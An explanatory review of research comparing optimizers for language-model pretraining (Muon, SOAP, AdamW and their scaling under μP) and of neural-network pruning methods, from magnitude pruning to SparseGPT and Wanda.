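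At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. NAdamW, which just adds Nesterov momentum to AdamW, did about as well as both. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.2 percent on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0 percent, so the small improvement in loss brought no visible improvement on tasks. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

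Training a model of fixed size on more data increased the speedups of the matrix-based optimizers, unlike increasing the model's size, but it also changed their ranking. Muon was best at lower ratios of data to model size, while SOAP and Kron overtook it at about eight times the Chinchilla ratio. The optimizer that performs best in a short test may therefore be the wrong choice for a much longer training run.

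### Why loss curves cross

Researchers often compare optimizers partway through training to save compute. Wen and colleagues found that this can rank them wrongly, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls.

Large steps make good progress, but they also keep the weights bouncing around instead of settling. The bouncing raises the loss, and most of that increase disappears once the steps become small. Suppose optimizer A has a loss of 3.10 near the end of a run, of which bouncing causes 0.02. Optimizer B has taken larger steps and has a loss of 3.12, of which bouncing causes 0.08. If lowering the learning rate only removed the bouncing, A would finish at 3.08 and B at 3.04, so anyone who stopped early would have wrongly chosen A.

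Weight decay can have a similar effect. When Wen and colleagues changed only the weight decay in one optimizer, the loss fell faster at first but levelled off sooner. They recommend comparing only finished runs, and they cite Moonshot's Muon paper as one that relied on intermediate results.

### A benchmark that ranks Muon lower

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned AdamW carefully but reached a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. In their largest comparison across training lengths, with 720 million parameters and batches of one million tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly beat all other methods, including Muon. AdEMAMix, which uses a slow average of old gradients, also did well on AlgoPerf's language model. MARS is designed to remove noise from the gradient before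 an AdamW-style update.

The ranking also depended on the length of training. For models with 124 million parameters trained with small batches, Moonshot's version of Muon was best after one billion tokens, and five other methods also beat AdamW. With more data, AdEMAMix took the lead and AdamW moved up to second. The original version of Muon did much worse than Moonshot's, which applies weight decay to all the parameters.

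Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that average out the noise.

This explanation works better for AdEMAMix than for MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with small batches and improved as batch size increased, ranking second at 262,000 tokens. Both methods also beat Muon at one million tokens, well within the range that Wen and colleagues used.

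For these larger models, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rate. In their searches at 520 million parameters, they usually chose 0.004 to 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million, carrying the values over from smaller models and leaving some optimizers untuned. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon's matrices and the embeddings separate learning rates, which helped Muon. These differences could plausibly reverse the ranking of Muon and MARS, but nobody has rerun the 720-million-parameter comparison with the higher rates. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so their results don't contradict its first place.

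### Lion and Sophia in larger models

The evidence on Lion and Sophia extends to somewhat larger models. Lion, found by automated search, uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. Sophia divides each weight's averaged gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature with respect to that weight.

In 2023, Jean Kaddour and colleagues compared Lion and Sophia with AdamW on two older kinds of language model, BERT (120 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). The three optimizers did about equally well, except on a few tasks where AdamW was better. Their ranking also changed as the learning rate fell. The models were trained to fill in missing words, so it wasn't clear that the result would transfer to models that predict the next word.

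Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, tested this by training 2.7-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate and one or two other settings on 50-million-parameter models, trying 365 combinations for each optimizer and architecture, then scaled these settings up for the larger models.

On text that the model saw only once, AdamW reached the lowest final loss. Lion was ahead early in training but fell behind later. Sophia reached the lowest loss only when a GPT-2-style model trained on a smaller set of text five times, and its steps took about 6 percent longer than AdamW's. AdamW had the best average score on four benchmarks in both cases. Each result comes from a single run, and weight decay stayed at the value each method's inventors recommended, so small differences between the three are uncertain. But neither Lion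 nor Sophia came close to a twofold gain.

### The case for a steady 1.4×

The evidence for Muon is stronger, since even sceptical researchers found a gain in small models. Qiu and colleagues argued that the gain had shrunk with size because researchers had scaled Muon's settings badly. Repeating a full search for the best settings on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers tune a small model and adjust its settings by rule for the larger one. If the rule suits AdamW better than Muon, Muon will seem to lose its advantage as models grow.

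Their rules come from the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed in 2021. μP sets learning rates so that one training step changes each layer's outputs by about the same amount in a wide network as in a narrow one.

In a layer with *d* inputs of typical size 1, Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the changes line up with the inputs and their effects add up. Each output therefore changes by about η*d*. To keep that change the same size as the width grows, Adam's learning rate should be proportional to 1/*d*.

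Muon needs a different rule. An input with *d*ᵢₙ entries of typical size 1 has a length of √*d*ᵢₙ. All the singular values of *UV*ᵀ are 1, so an input along the gradient's direction keeps its length, and the outputs change by a vector of length η√*d*ᵢₙ. Spread over *d*ₒᵤₜ outputs, this is a change of about η√(*d*ᵢₙ/*d*ₒᵤₜ) in each. To keep it constant, the learning rate must follow

η ∝ √(*d*ₒᵤₜ/*d*ᵢₙ)

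For a square matrix the ratio is 1, so Muon's learning rate should not change with width. Adam's should fall to a third when the width grows from 512 to 1,536.

Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction of each weight that weight decay removes per step, which is the learning rate η times the decay coefficient λ, should fall in proportion to 1/width for both AdamW and the matrix-based optimizers. Under μP, AdamW's η already falls with width, so developers can leave λ at its usual value of 0.1. Muon's η stays constant, so λ itself has to fall, in this case from 0.1 to about 0.033. Leaving it at 0.1 would make the decay in the wider model three times too strong, and the harm to Muon would increase as models grew.

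They tested the rules on four Llama-style models with the same widths and depths as those of Wen and colleagues. The models had 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by their count, which gives higher totals than Wen and colleagues' count. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo extensively on the smallest model, used the rules to scale the settings for the larger ones, and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as each of the three matrix-based optimizers to reach the same loss.

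When they left the learning rate and weight decay unscaled, the gains shrank quickly with size. Muon also did badly with AdamW's rule, which scales both settings by 1/width. Its multiplier at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1, about what Wen and colleagues had measured. To check that AdamW wasn't at a disadvantage, they doubled and halved each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay in the larger models, but none of these changes improved the results.

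μP did not work perfectly. Its mathematics describes networks of unlimited width, and the best learning rates for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo still drifted in real ones. Qiu and colleagues largely fixed this by splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size. They also caution that the best learning rate may need a further correction if the width grows more than tenfold, whereas their main comparison covered only a threefold increase. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, give an artificial problem in which Adam's best learning rate under μP shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. Tuning at smaller widths would have given no warning.

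### What still separates the two sides

The two studies trained models of the same shape and disagree about the largest one.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Batch size in tokens | at least 400,000 | about 130,000 |
| AdamW in the largest model | four settings extrapolated from searches on smaller models | learning rate and decay scaled by rule from the smallest model |
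| Muon in the largest model | only the learning rate extrapolated | learning rate and decay scaled by rule from the smallest model |
| Muon's speedup in the largest model | about 1.1× | about 1.4× |

Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether the 1.4× figure holds for the longer training that most released models receive. The amount of training data is unlikely to explain the disagreement, though, because Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters even with 20 tokens per parameter.

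Batch size doesn't explain it either. Muon generally gains more from large batches than AdamW does, so Qiu and colleagues' smaller batches should have reduced its advantage. They describe their 1.4× figure as a lower bound for this reason.

Weight decay is a better candidate, because Wen and colleagues retuned it for AdamW as the models grew but not for Muon. They kept a single value for Muon because it had worked almost equally well in their first six settings. If Qiu and colleagues are right, that value was too high at 1.2 billion parameters. A lower learning rate could have partly offset this, but it would have made Muon's steps too small.

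A follow-up led by the same first author supports this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) write that Muon's gains shrink under "standard constant decoupled weight decay", and propose a method called Hyperball to fix this. Hyperball holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant, so there is no weight decay to scale wrongly. Wen and colleagues say in a post that the drop from 30 to 10 percent in their earlier study led them to look for such a method. They report that Hyperball is 20 to 30 percent faster than training with weight decay in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Both sides now connect the decline to weight decay, though this doesn't prove that the earlier 1.1× was a tuning error.

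Qiu and colleagues may not have tuned AdamW enough. They searched thoroughly only at the smallest model size, and their later checks covered two settings in steps of a factor of two. Wen and colleagues also retuned AdamW's warmup and batch size. If such changes would have helped AdamW in Qiu and colleagues' larger models, the true gain over AdamW is below 1.4×. A direct test would train AdamW with one study's settings and Muon with the other's, on the same data.

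Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, shows how poor tuning can distort a trend with model size as well as a single result. Xin tested a proposal to weaken Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings, the change seemed to give a compute multiplier of 1.52, but this fell to 1.03 when Xin tuned the learning rate and decay separately for each version. The models were tiny, using 1.9 to 15 million parameters per token. Across that range, the advantage with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte (a measure of loss), which suggested that the trick would fade with scale, but the advantage with separate tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The evidence for this growth is tentative because the two larger sizes had one seed each and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin searched.

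Another study from 2026 covers longer training. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They summarized each optimizer with two factors in a formula for the loss:

*L* = *A*/(ρ_N *N*)^α + *B*/(ρ_D *D*)^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The factors ρ_N and ρ_D equal 1 for AdamW. An optimizer with a ρ_D of 2 gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two.

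| Optimizer | ρ_D, OLMo-style models | ρ_D, Llama-style models |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |

ρ_N was close to 1 in every case. Muon's gain on the Llama-style models matches the figure from Qiu and colleagues, and its gain on the OLMo-style models matches Moonshot's. Volkova and colleagues changed the architecture and the training data together, so the reason for the difference is unclear. They also chose most settings on the 50-million-parameter models and retuned only the learning rate at each size, so AdamW may have been weaker than in the study by Wen and colleagues.

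Their formula assumes that an optimizer's advantage doesn't change with model size. When they fitted it to models below one billion parameters, it predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of curves fitted separately to each optimizer. This is some evidence that the advantage doesn't decline steeply with size, at least in this range. The separate curves predicted poorly partly because very different combinations of *A*, α, *B* and β fitted the same runs almost equally well. Wen and colleagues' prediction for 7 billion parameters has a similar weakness, because it extends separate curves for AdamW and Muon, based on 16 runs, to a model almost six times as large as any they had trained.

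### Tests at larger scale in 2026

Moonshot has trained a trillion-parameter model with Muon, which shows that the method works at that size but not how AdamW would have performed. Khona and colleagues provide the largest direct comparison. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on three trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on one trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 billion in the smaller model and 8 billion in the larger).

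The AdamW baselines used batches of 25 million tokens. With the same batch size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-parameter model and had fewer sudden jumps. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a lower loss with batches twice as large, and therefore fewer steps over most of the run.

| Average score (%) | AdamW, 30B | Muon, 30B | AdamW, 72B | Muon, 72B (double batch) |
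|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon matched or beat AdamW on all three averages in the smaller model. In the larger one, it did better on coding but worse on mathematics, despite its lower loss.

Khona and colleagues reused AdamW's learning rates for Muon instead of tuning each optimizer separately. They applied Moonshot's rescaling, which makes the typical size of the two optimizers' updates equal. Qiu and colleagues call this rule incorrect for scaling Muon with width. For a *d* × *d* matrix, the rescaling multiplies *UV*ᵀ by a factor proportional to √*d*. If AdamW's learning rate falls as 1/*d*, Muon's effective learning rate then falls as 1/√*d*, when it should stay constant. Borrowed settings would normally put Muon at a disadvantage, so its lower loss is good evidence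 that it keeps some advantage in much larger models, but doesn't show whether that advantage would be 1.1× or 1.4× if each optimizer were tuned separately.

The batch sizes in these runs also differ greatly from those in the smaller studies. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW became less stable and less efficient at larger batch sizes, while Muon continued to train well. They suspect that larger batches reduce the noise in the gradient, which makes AdamW's running estimate of the size of each gradient entry unreliable. If so, tests with batches of a few hundred thousand tokens could understate Muon's value to companies that spread huge batches over thousands of chips.

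All of these speedups are measured in tokens or steps, but the cost of training also depends on how long each step takes. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on models that learn to generate data by removing noise, at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps. But Muon's steps took longer, so AdamW reached some intermediate losses in fewer hours, though Muon finished with the lower loss.

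The delay depends on how engineers divide the model among chips. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot benefited from software that happened to keep most matrices whole, and from an architecture with many small matrices. Later versions of that software dropped this arrangement. Volkova and colleagues also refitted their formula for the OLMo-style models using training time instead of tokens. Muon's factor of 2.08 for data became 1.01 for time, though its factor for model size rose to 1.22. SOAP's factor for time was still 1.44. Volkova and colleagues warn that these numbers depend heavily on the hardware and code, so a company would have to measure the time saved on its own system.

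## Pruning methods compared with removing the smallest weights

Pruning removes weights from a network to make it smaller. Magnitude pruning, a simple baseline, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It dates back to 1989, and more elaborate methods have often failed to beat it, although large language models are an important exception.

### How to decide which weights to remove

Most pruning methods start with a trained network, score each weight and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. This usually lowers accuracy, so they then retrain, or fine-tune, the remaining weights. Some repeat the removal and retraining several times. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero.

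Suppose a small layer has four inputs and two outputs, with these weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Magnitude pruning to 50 percent sparsity removes 0.05, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. It needs no data and almost no computation.

But removing a small weight can do more harm than removing a large one. Second-order methods therefore estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1989, uses the approximation

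increase in loss ≈ ½*hw*²

where *w* is the weight and *h* is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weight changes. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a score of 0.5, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a score of only 0.125, so this method would remove the larger weight.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, a refinement from the early 1990s, also accounts for how weights interact, and adjusts the weights it keeps. If inputs 3 and 4 in the example were always equal, only the sum of their weights, −0.2, would matter to output 1. The method could then remove the 0.3 and change the −0.5 to −0.2 without affecting the output.

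Variational dropout and L0 regularization learn during training which weights to remove. Variational dropout adds random noise to every weight and learns how much noise each can tolerate, so the noisiest weights can be removed at the end. L0 regularization adds a penalty for every weight that isn't zero. Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of weights, so the method multiplies each weight by a random gate that is sometimes exactly zero, and trains the gate's probabilities.

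All of these methods can remove individual weights, which is called unstructured pruning. This leaves zeros scattered through a matrix of the same shape, and most chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or layers. The smaller network runs faster on ordinary hardware, but it usually loses more accuracy at the same sparsity.

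### An audit of 81 papers

In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues collected results from 81 papers to find out which pruning method gives the best tradeoff between size and accuracy. They concluded that they couldn't tell from the published results.

The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the image classifier VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models can classify with over 99 percent accuracy. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Dozens of methods had never appeared in a later paper's comparison.

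Papers that used the same dataset and network often measured different things. Some used "pruned percent" for the share of weights removed and others for the share that remained. Three papers put the number of operations in the image classifier AlexNet at 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. Retraining also made comparisons harder. When different teams applied magnitude pruning to ResNet-50, another image classifier, their results varied nearly as much as those of different pruning methods.

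Blalock and colleagues also found that researchers had rediscovered old ideas. Magnitude pruning became popular after a 2015 paper but dates from 1989, as does the score used in SNIP, a method published in 2019. A few findings held up across many papers. Pruning can shrink a network considerably with little loss of accuracy, and at high sparsity many methods do better than removing weights at random. But switching to a more efficient architecture generally helps more than pruning an inefficient one.

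Researchers pruned more than 800 networks in shared code, using magnitude pruning, a score that multiplies each weight by its gradient, and random removal. Magnitude pruning generally beat the gradient score, and random removal did worst. But the gradient score did better than magnitude pruning on one network at less than tenfold compression. At 16-fold compression, the same method reached 88 percent accuracy with one seed and 61 percent with another.

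The results also depended on the starting network. Two copies of ResNet-56, trained with different learning rates, were each pruned in two ways: by comparing weights across the whole network and by comparing them only within each layer. The two methods did about equally well on one copy, but comparing across the whole network was better on the other at high compression. A paper that used only one starting network could have reported either result.

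An audit of published pruning papers can show how often they test rival methods against each other and whether their results are comparable, but it can't rank the methods because it relies on the papers' own numbers. Ranking them requires an experiment, which typically covers only a few methods and can't show whether those are typical or how carefully other researchers tested theirs. Blalock and colleagues found only two papers that had arguably controlled for all the differences the team identified, and both retested existing methods instead of proposing new ones.

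### Magnitude pruning against variational dropout and L0

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested variational dropout and L0 regularization, which had produced excellent results on small datasets. They used both methods on two larger tasks, translating English into German with a Transformer and classifying ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. They ran more than 4,000 experiments, kept the number of training steps the same for every method and set no limit on tuning.

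On the Transformer, L0 regularization and variational dropout did best at low to medium sparsity. Magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at 80 percent sparsity and above, and gave the best results for very sparse models. It did this while removing the same share of weights from every layer, although the other two methods could learn how much to remove from each. It also trained 1.24 times as fast as L0 regularization and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout.

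On ResNet-50, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning at most sparsity levels. With less than 4 percent of the parameters, it kept accuracy above 70 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for the full network. L0 regularization produced no useful sparse model in hundreds of attempts. Either the network kept its accuracy and all its weights, or it became sparse and its accuracy fell to chance.

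A bug is an unlikely explanation, because Gale and colleagues had reproduced the accuracy and training savings that L0's inventors reported on a smaller network. In that replication, however, none of the finished network's weights were zero. A gate that closes 10 percent of the time saves some computation during training, but its weight stays in the finished network, so the model is no smaller.

Gale and colleagues also found an easy way to improve magnitude pruning. The first layer of ResNet-50 holds 0.037 percent of the parameters. Pruning every layer to 98 percent sparsity left it with 188 weights, fewer than three for each of its outputs. The researchers left this layer unpruned, limited the last layer to 80 percent sparsity and trained for 1.5 times as many steps. Magnitude pruning then beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels. At 80 percent sparsity it reached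 76.52 percent accuracy, 0.17 points below the unpruned network.

Variational dropout didn't get the longer run, so this last comparison wasn't equal in training steps. But variational dropout still used more compute. Its run took 9.75 hours on 32 chips, or 312 chip-hours, while the longer magnitude-pruning run would have taken about 150 chip-hours.

### Whether the surviving weights matter

The other controlled study, *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018), tested whether a pruned network needs its old weights. The team gave pruned networks new random weights and trained them from scratch. Some runs had as many epochs, or passes through the data, as the original large network. Others had more, because each pass takes less computation in a smaller network.

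| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Old weights, retrained | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, some filters removed | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| VGG-11, half the channels removed | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights removed | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

Liu and colleagues tested six structured pruning methods and found that training the pruned network from scratch generally did as well as retraining the old weights, or better. They concluded that such methods are useful mainly for finding a good shape for the network. On some modern networks, though, removing the same share from every layer worked about as well.

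With unstructured pruning, however, training from scratch mostly fell short on ImageNet (last row of the table). Gale and colleagues repeated this test on ResNet-50 and the Transformer at sparsities from 50 to 98 percent and found that the gap widened as sparsity increased.

Both teams also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a sparse network can train to full accuracy if it starts from the initial weights it had inside the large network. Gale and colleagues could not reproduce this on their larger tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit on CIFAR-10 depended on the learning rate. When they removed 80 percent of VGG-16's weights and trained at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was 92.75 percent with the original initial weights and 92.07 percent with new random ones. At the usual rate of 0.1, the accuracies were nearly identical, at 93.74 and 93.72 percent.

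The main objection to the 2018 study also concerns a learning rate. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, pointed out that the 2018 team had retrained some of its pruned networks for only 20 epochs at a rate of 0.001, following an earlier paper. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) had already reported that pruned networks beat networks trained from scratch when the retraining schedule was better.

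Wang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 with 100 classes from ImageNet. They used L1-norm pruning, a structured form of magnitude pruning that removes the filters whose weights have the smallest total size. Raising the initial retraining rate to 0.1 put pruning clearly ahead when both methods had the same total number of epochs:

| Accuracy (%) | 50% pruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
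| From scratch | 82.90 | 79.37 | 76.67 |
| Pruned, same total epochs | 85.48 | 81.56 | 79.57 |
| Pruned, same total computation | 84.85 | 79.65 | 75.79 |

With equal computation, the advantage remained at 50 percent but disappeared at 90 and 95 percent. These results show that the 2018 conclusion depended on how the team retrained its networks. They don't settle the matter in favour of pruning because, as Wang and colleagues accept, a better schedule might also help training from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists studies on both sides. In its own tests, retraining the old weights generally did better, most clearly on ImageNet.

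A low learning rate hurt accuracy so much mainly because training stopped too early. In one test, a network with 95 percent of the filters removed from its pruned layers reached 30 percent accuracy after 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 78 percent after another 1,485 epochs.

Differences in retraining also distorted comparisons between pruning methods. The 2017 paper on L1-norm pruning retrained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, while many later papers used 0.01 and trained for longer. When Wang and colleagues retrained L1-norm pruned networks for 90 epochs, starting at 0.01, they reached 75.24 percent accuracy on ImageNet with 2.31 times fewer operations. Two methods from 2021 scored 75.16 and 75.36 percent with the same reduction in operations. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 could therefore have come from better retraining.

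### Pruning before training

Pruning a trained network does not reduce the computation used to train it, so some researchers have tried to choose which weights to remove before training begins. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues retested three such methods on four image classifiers. SNIP multiplies each initial weight by its gradient, GraSP estimates how removing a weight would affect gradient flow, and SynFlow measures how strongly each weight contributes to the paths through the network.

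All three generally beat random removal, but none was best in every setting, and removing the smallest initial weights was often competitive. None matched magnitude pruning after training. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow kept full accuracy up to 59 percent sparsity, while magnitude pruning after training kept it up to 93 percent.

Frankle and colleagues then randomly changed which weights each method removed within a layer, while keeping the number removed from each layer the same. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The elaborate scores were useful for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, but no better than chance for choosing which ones. The same shuffling lowered accuracy for magnitude pruning after training, so that method identifies individual weights worth keeping.

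Magnitude pruning after training has the advantage of using the trained weights, but it requires a full training run first. A method that prunes at the start could be worth using even if it's somewhat less accurate, as long as it reduces the compute needed for training. But a simple rule for how many weights to remove from each layer would probably work as well as these three scores.

### Why magnitude pruning fails in large language models

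Until 2023, magnitude pruning looked like a safe default for anyone who could retrain the model afterward. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters takes so much compute that researchers looked for ways to prune without retraining, and magnitude pruning did very badly in that setting.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed half the weights from Meta's OPT language models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Wanda and ran a similar test on the LLaMA models.

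| 50% sparsity, no retraining | Full model | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, perplexity | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | not in this test |
| OPT-175B, perplexity | 8.35 | about 43,000 | 8.21 | not in this test |
| LLaMA-7B, accuracy on seven tasks | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B, accuracy on seven tasks | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |

The damage varied between model families. Magnitude pruning reduced OPT-175B almost to guessing, but LLaMA-65B lost only about four points.

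Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to outlier features, a few internal values about 100 times larger than the rest. A tiny weight can matter a lot if it multiplies one of them. This is probably not the whole explanation, since outlier features appear in models with about 6 billion parameters or more, but magnitude pruning also ruined the smaller OPT-1.3B, raising its perplexity from 14.6 to about 17,000.

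SparseGPT and Wanda both take the inputs into account. They run 128 samples of ordinary web text through the model and record the inputs to each layer. Wanda scores a weight by its absolute value times the overall size of the input it multiplies:

score of *W*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input *j*'s squared values over all the sample tokens. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output and removes the same share of them for each output.

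In the small layer from earlier, suppose input 2 has a typical size of 10 and the other inputs have a typical size of 1. The scores for output 1 are then 0.8, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. Wanda keeps the weight of −0.1, which magnitude pruning removed, and drops the weight of −0.5. If the inputs are 1, 10, 1 and 1, output 1 is −0.4 before pruning, −0.2 after Wanda and 0.3 after magnitude pruning.

SparseGPT also considers correlations between inputs. It builds a matrix *H* = *XX*ᵀ + λ*I*, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and scores each weight by

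*W*ᵢⱼ² / [*H*⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

SparseGPT applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon score to one layer at a time. It works through the weight matrix column by column, adjusting the weights it hasn't reached yet to make up for those it has removed. Pruning the largest OPT model this way took about four hours on a single GPU. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged and can calculate its scores about 300 times as fast as SparseGPT.

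If we ignore correlations between inputs and set λ to zero, SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's, so the two rank weights identically. According to *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024), we get Wanda's score if we multiply each column of weights by the size of its input and then apply magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning still works in large language models once it accounts for the size of the inputs.

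Wanda compares weights separately for each output, and the benefit of doing so also depends on the setting. Sun and colleagues found that it consistently helped language models, even with plain magnitude pruning, but they saw no such trend in image classifiers. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* reports that comparing weights this way was slightly harmful once the method also updated the remaining weights.

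### Whether the score still matters after retraining

Much of SparseGPT's and Wanda's lead over magnitude pruning disappears when the pruned model is retrained. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) tested a limited form of retraining called local reconstruction, which adjusts one transformer block at a time so that its outputs match those of the same block in the unpruned model. This takes far less memory than training the whole model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it took 1.4 hours, compared with 19 hours for a standard lightweight form of fine-tuning that gave about the same result.

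Adjusting each weight matrix separately worked less well than adjusting each block as a whole, because small errors built up as they passed through later layers. In a 14-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 58.6 when matrices were adjusted separately and 12.9 when whole blocks were adjusted.

The table shows the average percent accuracy on seven tasks after Wagner and colleagues removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity.

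| Model | Magnitude, before | Wanda, before | SparseGPT, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, after | SparseGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 33.3 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 58.9 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

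In the largest model, reconstruction cut Wanda's lead over magnitude pruning from 18 points to less than one. Wagner and colleagues say the gaps between methods disappear as models get larger, but the trend isn't that regular. The gap closed in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while magnitude pruning was still three to four points behind in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In the models with 32 billion parameters or more, magnitude pruning had a lower perplexity than SparseGPT after reconstruction. The choice of score therefore seems to matter much less in large models after good retraining, but it still matters in some smaller ones.

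### Pruning a large language model or training a small one

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pruning a large language model with training a small one from scratch. Two of them had also worked on the 2018 study of image classifiers. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it with each of six methods, and retrained the pruned models on 50 billion more tokens. They also trained networks with the same structure from random weights on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens.

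| Average accuracy on eight tasks (%) | Scratch, 50B tokens | Pruned and retrained | Scratch, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, whole layers removed | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, channels removed | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP, channels and attention heads removed | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA, mixed parts removed | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 sparsity | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
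| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 sparsity | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

When each model was trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model won every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. Its advantage shrank as pruning removed more of the large model, and had nearly vanished when it removed 81 percent. The pruned model starts with some of what the large model learned, but heavier pruning preserves less of it.

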